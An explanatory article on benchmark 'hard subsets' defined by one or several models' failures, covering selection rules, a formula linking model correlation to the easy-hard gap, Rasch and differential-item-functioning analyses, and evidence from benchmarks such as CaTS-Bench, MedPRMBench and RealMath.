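# Benchmark difficulty splits defined by one model's failures, and whether they hold for other models

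## What is a difficulty split made from a model's failures?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, or of tasks that can be checked automatically, used to compare AI models. The main result is usually a score, the percentage of questions a model gets right. Evaluators often report a separate score for a subset of the questions. A difficulty split divides the questions into a harder and an easier part. People can choose the harder questions themselves, for instance by school grade, but many evaluators use a language model's failures instead. They run the model on every question, label the ones it gets wrong hard and the rest easy, and then score other models on each part.

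The *pool* is the full set of candidate questions before any model's answers are used to select or divide them. A *filter model* is a model whose right and wrong answers determine which questions count as hard. Several filter models used together form a *panel*, usually with a threshold, such as counting a question as hard if fewer than half of them answered it correctly. The questions that the filter model or panel failed make up the *hard subset*, and those it answered correctly make up the *easy subset*. An *outside model* is one whose answers were not used to make the split. A model's *gap* is its accuracy on the easy subset minus its accuracy on the hard subset, in percentage points. Its *pooled score* is its accuracy on the whole pool.

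### A worked example

Suppose the pool holds ten multiple-choice questions with four options each, and three invented models answer them as follows.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 60% |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | – | 60% |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | 60% |

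If A is the filter model, questions 1 to 6 are easy and questions 7 to 10 are hard. B gets 83% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones, a gap of 58 points. C gets 67% and 50%, a gap of 17 points. A gets 100% and 0% by definition, whatever the questions are. Its 0% is below the *guessing floor*, the accuracy expected from random answering, which is 25% with four options.

The three models are level on the pool, yet their scores on the hard subset depend on who did the filtering:

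| Filter | Hard questions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| B alone | 6, 8, 9, 10 | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| C alone | 4, 6, 7, 10 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Panel of all three, fewer than half correct | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Only question 10 is hard under every rule. The other questions enter or leave the hard set as the filter changes, and A and B swap positions when one replaces the other.

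### The selection rules

Evaluators differ mainly in how many failures they require and from how many models. Some use the errors of a single model. *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024) built its test set from the 1,010 of 1,835 items that human graders judged GPT-4 to have failed, so GPT-4 scores zero on it by construction. The hard subset of *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models describe time series, also uses one model's errors.

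Well-known benchmarks more often use a panel of models with a threshold. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) started from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They ran eight small open models on it and dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. Four of the eight were versions of Llama-2, so half the panel came from one *model line*, a group of models that share a developer's base model or descend from it.

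BigCodeBench-Hard, a subset of 148 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 programming tasks, uses a similar threshold as one of several criteria. According to Hugging Face's *Announcing BigCodeBench-Hard, and More* (2024), its builders first kept the 626 tasks that closely resembled real queries on the programming forum Stack Overflow. From these they selected tasks that need more than two software libraries, have a long reference solution, and have a solve rate below 50% among all the models on the benchmark's leaderboard. A task that nearly every model fails is therefore excluded if its reference solution is short. BigCodeBench-Hard also excludes tasks that exactly half the models solve, whereas MMLU-Pro keeps such questions.

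Other builders used a much lower threshold for "hard". Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) built *DEONTICBENCH*, a set of 6,232 tasks about applying written rules, such as tax statutes and airline baggage policies. They ran three models twice on each task and marked it as potentially hard if any of the six runs failed. If each run had a 90% chance of solving a task and the runs were independent, the task would still be marked about 47% of the time. Human reviewers then removed noisy and ambiguous cases. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a set of 642 software engineering tasks from real code repositories, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) required failures by at least two of five model families. They found 54 candidates and kept 51 after expert review. Engineers edited the instructions of 39 of those tasks after the selection, so some of the failures used to define the split occurred on an earlier wording.

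Strict splits exclude a question after a single success. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics. Its Apex set includes a competition problem only if four models each fail it in all four attempts, and twelve problems qualified. A companion shortlist has 48 easier problems. The leading models of the time scored roughly 50% on it, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which uses both sets to test a newer model. *RealMath* (2025) applies a milder rule to questions drawn from research papers, counting a question as hard if none of four older models answered it.

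It is also possible to do without a threshold, rank the whole pool by difficulty and cut off the top. Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *LingLanMedBench*, did this for 25,620 questions on traditional Chinese medicine, using the scores of 14 models. Their difficulty index is

D = (1 − μ) + 0.5σ,

where μ is the mean score of the 14 models on an item and σ is, by their definition, the variance of those scores. The 400 items with the highest D in each of 13 subtasks form the hard subset, 5,200 in total. Where answers earn partial credit, the second term counts an item as harder when models disagree about it. Where answers are simply right or wrong, the variance depends on the mean alone and the term never changes the ranking. The choice of variance matters, though. The symbol σ usually stands for the standard deviation, and with that in the formula an item that one of the 14 models solved would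 rank as harder than an item that none of them solved.

### Why evaluators build hard subsets

Dou and colleagues call the hard split the most enabling contribution of their work. They explain that leading models now score close to the maximum on many benchmarks, which is known as saturation. An average over thousands of tasks can then hide real differences between models, and it is still expensive to compute. A small hard set is meant to make experiments more focused and more affordable.

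Saturation is easy to see in SWE-Bench Pro V2. The best of the eleven systems tested solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks and the weakest solves 87.2%, a spread of about 12 points. On the 51 hard tasks, the spread is 45 points, from 52.9% to 98.0%. Dan and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash solve the same number of the other 591 tasks, but 46 and 30 of the hard ones, respectively. However, the hard subset does not separate the top four systems.

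MMLU-Pro was created in response to the same problem two years earlier, when the strongest models scored between 86% and 87% on MMLU. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo grew from 1 point on MMLU to 9 on MMLU-Pro. That increase can't be attributed to the filter alone, because Wang and colleagues also added new questions and raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten. Writing new questions is the main alternative to splitting old ones. MathArena, for example, has retired its competition benchmarks and now draws new questions from recent research papers.

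Running only a hard set can cost much less than running the full benchmark. DeonticBench's five hard sets contain 251 tasks in total, about 4% of the benchmark, and Hugging Face recommends BigCodeBench-Hard when the budget is limited. But small sets give imprecise scores. The best score on DeonticBench's hard tax calculations is 44.4%, and with only 35 tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 29% to 60%. An interval that wide hides many of the differences between models that a hard set is meant to show.

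Researchers also use hard subsets to diagnose errors, because these subsets give them more errors to study. Dou and colleagues classified the errors in hard cases that three leading models had failed on every try. In housing law, more than 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule, while in airline baggage fees most were numerical. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) tests a medical assistant only on HealthBench Hard, 1,000 health queries that leading models handle badly, to find blind spots and limit computing costs. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), which compares prompting strategies for programming, uses only BigCodeBench-Hard, because a prompt can make little difference on easy tasks if a model already solves nearly all of them.

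### Releasing the hard part, or reporting both

The term "hard subset" covers two practices. Some benchmark builders publish only the questions that pass the filter. MMLU-Pro does this for the questions it took from MMLU, as does Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written test that accepted only questions leading models had failed. Others publish the full set and also report results on the hard questions. Hua and colleagues give every model two scores, and the leading model's score falls from 51.1 on the full benchmark to 31.9 on the hard subset.

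A score on a hard-only release gives little information about accuracy on the full pool, because the release deliberately leaves out the questions that most models can answer. Readers also can't use it to calculate the gap between easy and hard accuracy. When both the full and hard scores are available, they can work out the easy score by subtraction. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 solves 560 of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 and 27 of the 51 hard ones. It therefore solves 533 of the remaining 591, or 90.2%, and its gap is about 37 points. Most results tables make it natural to compare the hard score with the full score instead, which gives a smaller gap of about 34 points because the full set includes the hard tasks.

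The subtraction fails if the leftover questions include hard ones. DeonticBench set aside only some of the tasks it had confirmed as hard and returned the rest to the main pool for training, so the tasks outside its hard set are a mix of hard and easy ones.

### Three claims that need different evidence

A reader may conclude from a split that the hard questions are harder for every model, that models keep the same ranking on them, or that the selection puts no model at a disadvantage. Each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

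Questions in the hard subset are probably harder for models in general if models that were not used to make the split also score lower on them, preferably models from several model lines. The filter model's own gap can't show this, because its failures defined the split. The drop in LingLanMedBench is weak evidence for a similar reason. The 14 models used to rank the items are also the 14 in the main results, so picking the items on which they did worst was almost bound to lower their average. Some benchmark builders claim less. One criterion for the hard subset of *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of error detection in medical reasoning, is that GPT-4o-mini fails all eight attempts. The benchmark's documentation presents the subset as a stress test that depends on the model and does not promise that it is uniformly harder.

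The ranking of models can change on the hard questions even if every model scores lower on them. Gemini 3.8 Flash beats Claude Sonnet 5 on the full SWE-Bench Pro V2, by 94.9% to 93.2%, but trails it on the hard tasks, by 58.8% to 88.2%. Judging such a change requires comparing the ranking on the hard subset with the rankings on the full pool and on random subsets of the same size, because models with close scores can swap places on any small set of questions. With 51 tasks, a single answer changes a score by about two percentage points.

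A hard subset can be unfair to the models whose failures selected it. The *own-vote penalty* is the number of points such a model loses on the subset because its own answers helped to select it. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) shows why this penalty cannot be negative when the same answers are used for selection and scoring. A panel member's answer affects whether a question is kept only when the rest of the panel is at the threshold, and the question is then kept only if the member failed it. Measuring the penalty requires a comparison in which an outside model replaces the member on the panel. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, acknowledges that its hard subset is biased by construction, because it consists of the 245 items, out of 2,092, that at least one of the seven graders under test got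 wrong. The study therefore adds 139 items that another model rewrote to be harder, without reference to the graders' errors.

Without such a check, an effect of the selection can be mistaken for a finding about the models. Dou and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 outperforms GPT-5.2 on the hard sets in four of their five domains, and suggest that stronger general reasoning does not carry over to their tasks. However, they selected those tasks using the failures of three models, which included GPT-5.2 but not GPT-5.1. Their main results cover only the hard sets, so they do not show whether GPT-5.2 is weaker or scores lower because its own failures were used in the selection.

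## Why would one model's failures predict another's?

A hard subset built from one model's errors is harder for a second model only if the two models tend to fail the same questions. The phi coefficient, r, measures how strong this tendency is. It is the ordinary correlation between the two models' scores, with each question scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. It equals 1 if both models get exactly the same questions right, and 0 if one model's success on a question doesn't help predict the other's. Together with each model's overall accuracy, r determines exactly how much lower the second model's accuracy is on the hard subset than on the other questions.

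### From correlation to gap

Let p be the filter model's accuracy on the pool and q the other model's. Let E be the other model's accuracy on the easy subset and H its accuracy on the hard subset. The easy subset makes up a share p of the pool, so

q = pE + (1 − p)H.

Both models answer a share pE of all the questions correctly. The covariance of two columns of ones and zeros is the share of rows in which both hold a one, minus the product of the two averages:

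covariance = pE − pq = p(E − q) = p(1 − p)(E − H).

The gap, E − H, is therefore the covariance divided by p(1 − p). Phi is the same covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)). Substituting one into the other gives

gap = r × √(q(1 − q)) / √(p(1 − p)).

The formula does not depend on why the models fail, so it holds for any pool and any two models. It also covers splits made by a panel, where p is the share of questions labelled easy and r is the correlation between that label and the other model's answers.

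When p and q are equal, the gap in percentage points is 100 times r. The three invented models in the ten-question example all scored 60%, so B's gap of 58 points under filter A means r is 0.58, and C's gap of 17 points means r is 0.17.

For the filter model itself, q equals p and r equals 1, so the formula gives the 100-point gap that the split guarantees. A filter model that answered at random would have the same gap, while every other model's gap would be close to zero, so the filter model's own gap carries no information about the questions. A second run of the filter model would usually give an r below 1, because some failures in a single run are bad luck.

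### How accuracy changes the gap

Suppose the filter model and a second model both score 60% and r is 0.45. The second model then gets 78% of the easy questions right and 33% of the hard ones, a gap of 45 points. If the second model scored 80% and r stayed the same, the gap would be about 37 points. If it scored 90%, r could not be 0.45, because the formula would give a gap of about 28 points and require the second model to score 101% on the easy questions. At that score, the second model fails only 10% of the pool while the filter model fails 40%, so the second model must answer at least three quarters of the filter model's failures correctly. The gap therefore can't exceed 25 points, and r can't exceed 0.41.

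An r of 0.40 is possible at all the accuracies in the following table, where the filter model again scores 60%.

| Other model's pooled score | Easy subset | Hard subset | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33.1% | 0.4% | 32.7 |
| 40% | 56.0% | 16.0% | 40.0 |
| 60% | 76.0% | 36.0% | 40.0 |
| 80% | 93.1% | 60.4% | 32.7 |
| 90% | 99.8% | 75.3% | 24.5 |

The models at 20% and 80% have the same gap, although one solves almost none of the hard questions and the other solves 60% of them. The term √(q(1 − q)) is largest when q is 50% and shrinks as q approaches 0% or 100%. A small gap may therefore reflect high or low overall accuracy, and need not mean that a model handles hard questions better.

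Converting gaps back into r makes them easier to compare. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have similar gaps of about 37 and 39 points, but their pooled scores are 87.2% and 94.9%. Solving the formula for r gives 0.30 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.48 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so Gemini 3.8 Flash's failures are more closely tied to the hard label.

The gap also depends on the filter model's accuracy. If the 90% model in the last row did the filtering, the gap, now measured on the 60% model, would be 65 points instead of 24.5, with r still at 0.40. Expressed as fractions, the two gaps always multiply to r². A large gap may therefore only mean that the filter model was very accurate and left a small hard subset.

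### How strongly models' answers correlate

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) includes a recent measurement. The paper mainly studies whether models abandon a right answer when the prompt attributes a wrong one to someone else, but Ravikiran and Vohra first asked every question without such a hint. They used 5,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and its Indian-language counterpart, with 1,000 each in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Four models from different developers answered without extended reasoning: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B.

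Ravikiran and Vohra report Spearman rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.52 between pairs of these models. Spearman correlation equals phi when every answer is either right or wrong. The models' accuracies ran from 43% to 59%, close enough to 50% that the two square roots in the formula almost cancel. So if any one of the four had been the filter, the other three would have had gaps of roughly 40 to 52 points.

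Mixing languages could inflate these correlations, since all the models might do worse in the same languages. Average accuracy was 62% on the English questions and 48% on the others. For two models with those averages, this difference adds only about 0.01 to r, so most of the correlation must come from something else.

Correlations can be very different on another pool. *ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, reports an r of 0.94 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.91 to 0.92 among three open-weight models from different developers. But r is only 0.07 between GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The builders had used those two models and Gemini 2.5 Flash to filter the questions, removing every question that all three answered correctly. The paper warns that this lowers the correlations among the three and can even make them negative.

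Filtering can reverse the sign of the correlation. Suppose two models each score 60%, with an r of 0.40. There are then 45.6% of the questions that both models answer correctly. If an evaluator removes those questions, the correlation on the rest is −0.36. The r in the gap formula must therefore come from the pool before any filtering, and a value measured on one pool may not apply to another.

Phi measures whether models fail the same questions, but not whether they give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions, two models that both failed a question chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they were choosing at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on questions with up to ten options, they chose the same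 wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

Agreement was higher for models that shared a developer or a base architecture, and for more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. These figures suggest that many failures have a common cause, such as a tempting wrong option or a wrong answer key. However, r can't be calculated from them, because they leave out questions that only one of the two models failed.

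It can also be hard to tell whether two models are independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both failed, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. An evaluator who used one to check a difficulty split based on the other's failures might be testing a near copy.

### One difficulty for every question

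The simplest explanation for a positive r is that some questions are harder than others for every model. The Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing, expresses this idea in its plainest form. It gives each question i a single difficulty βᵢ and each language model j a single ability θⱼ. The probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ)).

In the one-parameter item response model, a language model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability, a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher, and an 88% chance if it is two units higher. The name refers to each question's single parameter, its difficulty. Statisticians usually also assume that answers are independent once ability and difficulty are known, so that one answer gives no further information about another.

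Under the Rasch model's assumptions, the probability of success falls as difficulty rises, at every level of ability. If the questions differ in difficulty, those that a filter model fails are harder on average than those it answers correctly, so every other model has a lower expected score on them. The Rasch model also predicts that a more able outside model will have a higher expected score than a weaker one on any subset, because it is more likely to answer each question correctly.

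The size of the gap depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. Suppose half the questions have a difficulty of −1.6 and half have 1.6. A model with an ability of 0 gets 83% of the easier half and 17% of the harder half. If one such model's failures define the split, another such model scores 44 points higher on the questions the first model solved than on those it failed. That is less than the 66-point difference between the easier and harder halves, because the first model fails some of the easier questions and solves some of the harder ones. With difficulties of −0.5 and 0.5, the gap would be only 6 points. Differences in the spread of difficulty may be one reason r varies so much between pools.

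The gap and the correlation also depend on the outside model's ability. In the pool with the wide spread, an outside model with an ability of 2 has a gap of only 25 points, and its correlation with the filter model is 0.30 instead of 0.44, even though the questions are the same. The earlier table is therefore a simplification, because it holds r fixed while accuracy varies.

The Rasch model predicts real answers fairly well. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Kordi, Nayak and colleagues fitted it to the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. They then tested Qwen3 models that were not used in the estimates, and accuracy fell consistently from the easier groups to the harder ones. The estimated difficulty was only weakly related to human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. In MMLU-Pro,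 for instance, questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier for the models.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *BBQ* page reports a more direct test, on a benchmark about social stereotypes. The lab fitted the Rasch model to 80% of the answers that 81 models gave to 999 questions, then predicted whether each of the remaining answers was right. The AUC was 0.906, which means that a randomly chosen right answer from the held-out 20% had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen wrong one about 91% of the time.

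Good predictions don't prove that a benchmark measures a single ability, though. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), a method for auditing individual test questions, uses the same benchmark as an example of one that measures more than one ability. One question describes a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber. It tests for age bias but also requires the model to keep track of who is who, so two models could fail it for different reasons.

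Evaluators make a similar simplification when they rank models by average score. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs*, point out that treating the average as a sufficient summary of performance implies a single underlying ability. The Rasch model also assumes that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply, and it has no guessing floor, so its predicted accuracy on very hard questions approaches zero.

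### Questions that favour one model line

The Rasch model breaks down when a question is harder for one group than for another at the same level of ability. Specialists in testing call this differential item functioning. Columbia Public Health's *Differential Item Functioning* page quotes a definition of the underlying problem: people from two populations are identical on the quality being measured but score differently. For language models, the populations can be model lines. Adding a term for the line gives

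log-odds of a right answer = θⱼ − βᵢ + δ,

where δ depends on both the question and the line. If δ is zero everywhere, the Rasch model holds again.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that a test may not measure the same thing in every language model, because developers fine-tune their models to different degrees and on different data. For example, extra training on legal questions would raise a model's legal score without raising its general ability.

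The language of a question can affect some models more than others. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) used a Rasch model to compare about 80 models on questions about local culture, asked in English and in the local language. After adjusting for general proficiency in each language, models accessed cultural knowledge better in the local language in nearly every case. This advantage was larger for models built in the region, by 0.70 units for Chinese, 0.60 for Arabic and 0.30 for French. A shift of 0.70 units raises a 50% chance of success to 67%.

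*Differential item functioning as an item-level diagnostic for LLM benchmarks* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of two model families. As Li summarises it, the study matched descendants of Llama and Qwen on total score and compared their results question by question. In five of six benchmarks, more than a third of the questions showed large differences between the families. Lee and colleagues also identified two features of questions that predicted which family would do better, and used them to sort held-out questions. On two reasoning benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, the families nearly tied before this sorting, but each led by 6 to 11 points on the questions predicted to favour it.

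Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, applied a stricter test to five model lines and five benchmarks. They allowed each model between 8 and 128 abilities instead of one, so that a difference in, say, mathematical skill would not count as an effect of the model's line. They also split the accounts that published the models in half and estimated the effects separately in each half. The effects in one half reappeared in the other, so they are unlikely to be chance patterns in a few models.

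Zheng and Yang then kept the half of each benchmark on which the lines differed least. Overall rankings hardly changed. But among pairs of models from different lines that had been within one point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped places in four of the five benchmarks. That was 17 to 29 percentage points more than on comparable random subsets. No line gained consistently across benchmarks.

Models from the same line can also fail on different questions. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares OpenBuddy and Smaug, two models based on Llama-3-70B. Their totals on BIG-Bench Hard differ by only 7 correct answers out of 5,761, but one scores higher on a task about adjective order and the other on a task about logical deduction.

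*RankLLM* (2026), a method that ranks models by the difficulty of the questions they solve, provides some evidence in the other direction. Across 30 models, a single model line dominated the failures on only 246 of 35,550 questions (0.69%). But a question counted only if one line accounted for more than 90% of its estimated difficulty. A question can be much harder for Llama models than for Qwen models and still fall far below that threshold, so this result is compatible with the one from Lee and colleagues.

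Differences between lines of models must be large to remove the gap. In a variant of the invented pool with difficulties of −1.6 and 1.6, each question is one unit easier for one of two lines than for the other, and each line is favoured on half the questions at each difficulty. All models still score 50% overall. A filter model from the first line produces a gap of 43 points for other models in its line and 39 points for models in the second. If the difference between the lines is two units, the gaps are 41 and 25 points, so the questions that one line fails are still harder for the other.

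## Do models that took no part in the split show the same gap?

Outside models usually score lower on the hard subset too, but their gaps vary widely and are far smaller than the filter model's own 100 points. The evidence comes from a few benchmarks whose builders tested outside models on questions of different difficulty. Most of these builders wanted to know only whether scores fell, so readers often have to calculate the size of the gap from the published numbers.

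### A direct test with five outside models

*CaTS-Bench* contains the most direct test. Its main task is describing time series in words, but it also has multiple-choice questions. In some, the model picks which of four captions, number series or line plots matches the one in the question. In others, it compares two series to find, for example, which has the higher mean or the earlier peak.

The builders ran one model, Qwen 2.5 Omni, on the full pool of about 38,400 questions and put the roughly 7,000 it got wrong in the hard subset, so it must have answered about 82% of the pool correctly. They then drew 600 questions at random from those it had answered correctly, and compared five other models on these easy questions and the hard ones.

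| Model | Easy | Hard | Gap in points | Estimated pooled score | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 2.5 | 72% | 43% | 29 | 67% | 0.24 |
| Idefics 2 | 65% | 46% | 19 | 62% | 0.15 |
| Phi-4 | 61% | 46% | 15 | 58% | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.2 | 54% | 49% | 5 | 53% | 0.04 |
| SmolVLM | 53% | 48% | 5 | 52% | 0.04 |

The last two columns are estimates. The pooled score weights the easy result at 82% and the hard result at 18%, and r comes from the gap formula in the previous section.

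*CaTS-Bench* concludes that the filtered questions are "broadly harder, not uniquely harder for Qwen". The claim that they are not uniquely harder for Qwen is sound, because all five gaps have the same sign and three are much too large to be sampling error. The claim that they are broadly harder is more doubtful, because the largest gap is almost six times the smallest. For Llama-3.2 and SmolVLM, the split hardly separates easy questions from hard ones.

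Sampling error matters for those two models. The standard error of a gap is

√(E(1 − E)/n₁ + H(1 − H)/n₂),

where E and H are the accuracies on the easy and hard questions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions. The easy set has 600 questions, but the paper does not give the number of hard questions behind these scores. If the models answered all 7,000, the standard error of SmolVLM's gap is 2.1 points and its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 9 points. If they answered only 460, the size of the benchmark's original test set, the standard error is 3.1 points and the interval runs from about −1 to 11, which includes zero. Phi-4's gap is almost five standard errors from zero even in the second case.

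The two small gaps together are weaker evidence than gaps from two separate experiments would be, because both models answered the same 600 easy questions. If that sample happened to be slightly too easy, it would have widened both gaps.

The implied correlations, 0.04 to 0.24, are well below the 0.40 to 0.52 that Ravikiran and Vohra found between four models on other multiple-choice questions. The estimates assume that Qwen 2.5 Omni filtered the full pool of 38,400 questions, and that the hard questions in the comparison are typical of the 7,000. The first assumption is uncertain because the main text describes a starting pool of 4,000 questions per type, or 28,000 across the seven types. Qwen 2.5 Omni's accuracy would then be 75%, but the correlations would still be only 0.04 to 0.26.

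### Guessing and the mix of question types

The five models score between 43% and 49% on the hard questions. Random guessing gets 25% of the four-option questions right and 50% of the two-option ones, so how much of these scores comes from guessing depends on the mix of questions.

The original test set has 300 four-option questions and 160 two-option questions, so random guessing would score 33.7% on average. The paper does not report the mix for the hard questions in the comparison. If the mix was the same, all five models scored 9 to 15 points above chance. If 84% of the hard questions had two options, guessing would score 46%, and the five models did no better than chance.

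The benchmark's main results list each model's accuracy by question type on the 460 questions. Weighted by the number of questions of each type, these accuracies average about 36% for SmolVLM and 55% for Phi-4. In the comparison of easy and hard questions, the same models score 48% and 46% on the hard part. These differences of 12 and 9 points are large relative to the standard error of about 2.3 points for a random sample of 460, which suggests that the two sets of hard questions differ in composition.

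The released questions have also changed. The appendix offers the full pool and the 7,000 hard questions for users who want the whole range of difficulty. The main test set was originally 460 of the hard questions, chosen at random. It now has 910, because the builders added six groups of 75 questions on finding the value of a series at a given time. The five gaps therefore do not show how much harder the current test set is than the pool.

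A mix of question formats can produce a gap between the easy and hard subsets even when every model guesses. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of seven question types, three with four options and four with two, and the filter model guesses every answer. It gets a quarter of the four-option questions right and half of the two-option ones, so two-option questions make up 73% of the easy subset but only 47% of the hard subset. A second model that also guesses would score 43.2% on the easy questions and 36.8% on the hard ones.

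That is a gap of 6.4 points, larger than the gap for Llama-3.2 or SmolVLM. The example is an extreme case, because Qwen 2.5 Omni could not have reached 75% or 82% by guessing every answer. But it shows why a small gap on a mixed pool is weak evidence. Separate gaps for the two-option and four-option questions would remove this effect, but *CaTS-Bench* does not report them.

Guessing can also hide a gap. On the questions about matching line plots, the models in the main results score between 17% and 34%, around the 25% expected from chance, while people score 95%. If Qwen 2.5 Omni was also guessing, its failures on these questions were random. Its labels for them would be meaningless, and including them would pull every model's overall gap towards zero.

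### Filters made from several small models

Men, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check in *Agent-RewardBench*, with a design that avoids the problem of mixed formats. Their benchmark tests how well models judge the work of AI agents. Each question describes a task, such as finding a button on a web page or planning a trip, and offers two responses. The model must choose the better one, so the guessing floor is always 50%.

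For each task, the researchers made ten such pairs and gave them to three small models: Pixtral-12B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL2-8B. Each model judged every pair once in each order, so that a habit of picking the first response would not affect the result. The researchers then sorted the pairs into easy, medium and hard by the small models' accuracy. All ten pairs belong to the same task, so differences in subject or format can't explain why some are harder.

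When Men and colleagues averaged the accuracy of other models, leaving out the three filters, the pairs that were hard for the small models were also relatively hard for the rest. They published the averages only as a chart and gave no results for individual models, so some models could show no gap or a reversed one. Some may also not be fully independent of the filters, because LLaVA-OneVision-7B is built on Qwen2 and the benchmark's results include two Qwen2-VL models.

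Weak models can show little gap on the final set of 1,136 pairs. Men and colleagues chose mostly pairs of medium difficulty, because pairs that are too hard don't separate models well. Even so, the best model tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, averages only 61.6%, and three of the nine models not used in the filtering score between 47.8% and 50.4%, about what guessing would give.

A model can also score below chance. On the safety questions, some of which contain pop-ups designed to trick an agent into a harmful action, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right response only 22.4% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. When models tend to choose the same wrong answer, accuracy on a hard subset can fall well below chance, and the gap can be larger than if the models had guessed at random on that subset.

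### A small drop in medical reasoning

The gap is much smaller in *MedPRMBench*. Models in this benchmark read a step-by-step solution to a medical question and mark each step right or wrong. The main measure, PRMScore, averages one score for catching wrong steps and another for accepting correct ones. On a hard subset of 700 examples, eight of nine leading models score lower than on the full test set. The average drop is 1.5 points, and the largest is 3.5, for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

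If each model were equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight of the nine would fall only about 2% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because all nine judged the same 700 examples. But random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the drop. When the researchers ran four of the models five times each on a sample of 800 questions, each model's results varied by less than 0.4 points.

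It is less clear that the drop comes from a model's failures, because the hard subset also favours errors that leave the final answer unchanged and have little clinical importance. Such errors may be hard to notice whether or not any filter model failed the underlying question. Separating the two effects would require comparing equally subtle errors from questions the filter model failed and questions it solved.

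There are at least three reasons to expect a small difference here. First, the comparison is with the full test set, which includes the hard examples. If the score behaved like ordinary accuracy, comparing the 700 hard examples with the rest of the 6,500 would raise the average drop from 1.5 to about 1.7 points.

A more important reason is that the builders had already filtered the full test set for difficulty. They started with about 226,000 medical questions, had GPT-4o-mini answer each one eight times, and kept only those it answered correctly at most four times. The hard subset was therefore drawn from a pool that lacked most of the questions that were easy for GPT-4o-mini. The difference could have been much larger if the builders had compared the hard subset with the original questions.

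The filter model, GPT-4o-mini, also had to answer the medical questions, while the nine tested models had to find errors in solutions they had not written. A question can be hard to answer even when the error in a solution to it is easy to spot. The small drop is therefore evidence about whether difficulty carries over between tasks as well as between models.

### An early comparison without an easy subset

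TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, is an early example of a benchmark whose questions were chosen partly by a model's failures. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on GPT-3, and removed most of those it answered correctly, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 "unfiltered" questions, which they did not test on GPT-3.

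The two groups are not hard and easy subsets, because the unfiltered questions were not chosen because GPT-3 answered them correctly. GPT-3 might fail many of them, since the authors wrote them with its weaknesses in mind. If these new questions were nearly as difficult as the filtered ones, the difference between the groups would understate the effect of filtering. It would also reflect any change in how the authors wrote questions between the two rounds. Using a filter model to divide a single pool of questions written beforehand avoids both problems.

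### Larger gaps in research mathematics

*RealMath* provides the clearest example of a gap that persists in stronger models. Its questions require an exact answer, such as a number or a formula, so guessing hardly helps. Four older or weaker models from different model lines set the difficulty levels: Llama 3.3-70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen3-235B. A question is easy if three or four of them solved it, medium if one or two did, and hard if none did.

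The builders then tested models that they had not used to set the levels. On 633 questions from mathematics papers, OpenAI's o3 solved 97.5% of the easy questions, 81.4% of the medium ones and 27.9% of the hard ones. Its combined score on the easy and medium questions is therefore at least 53.5 points above its score on the hard ones, whatever the mix of easy and medium. That gap is almost twice the largest among the five models tested on time series.

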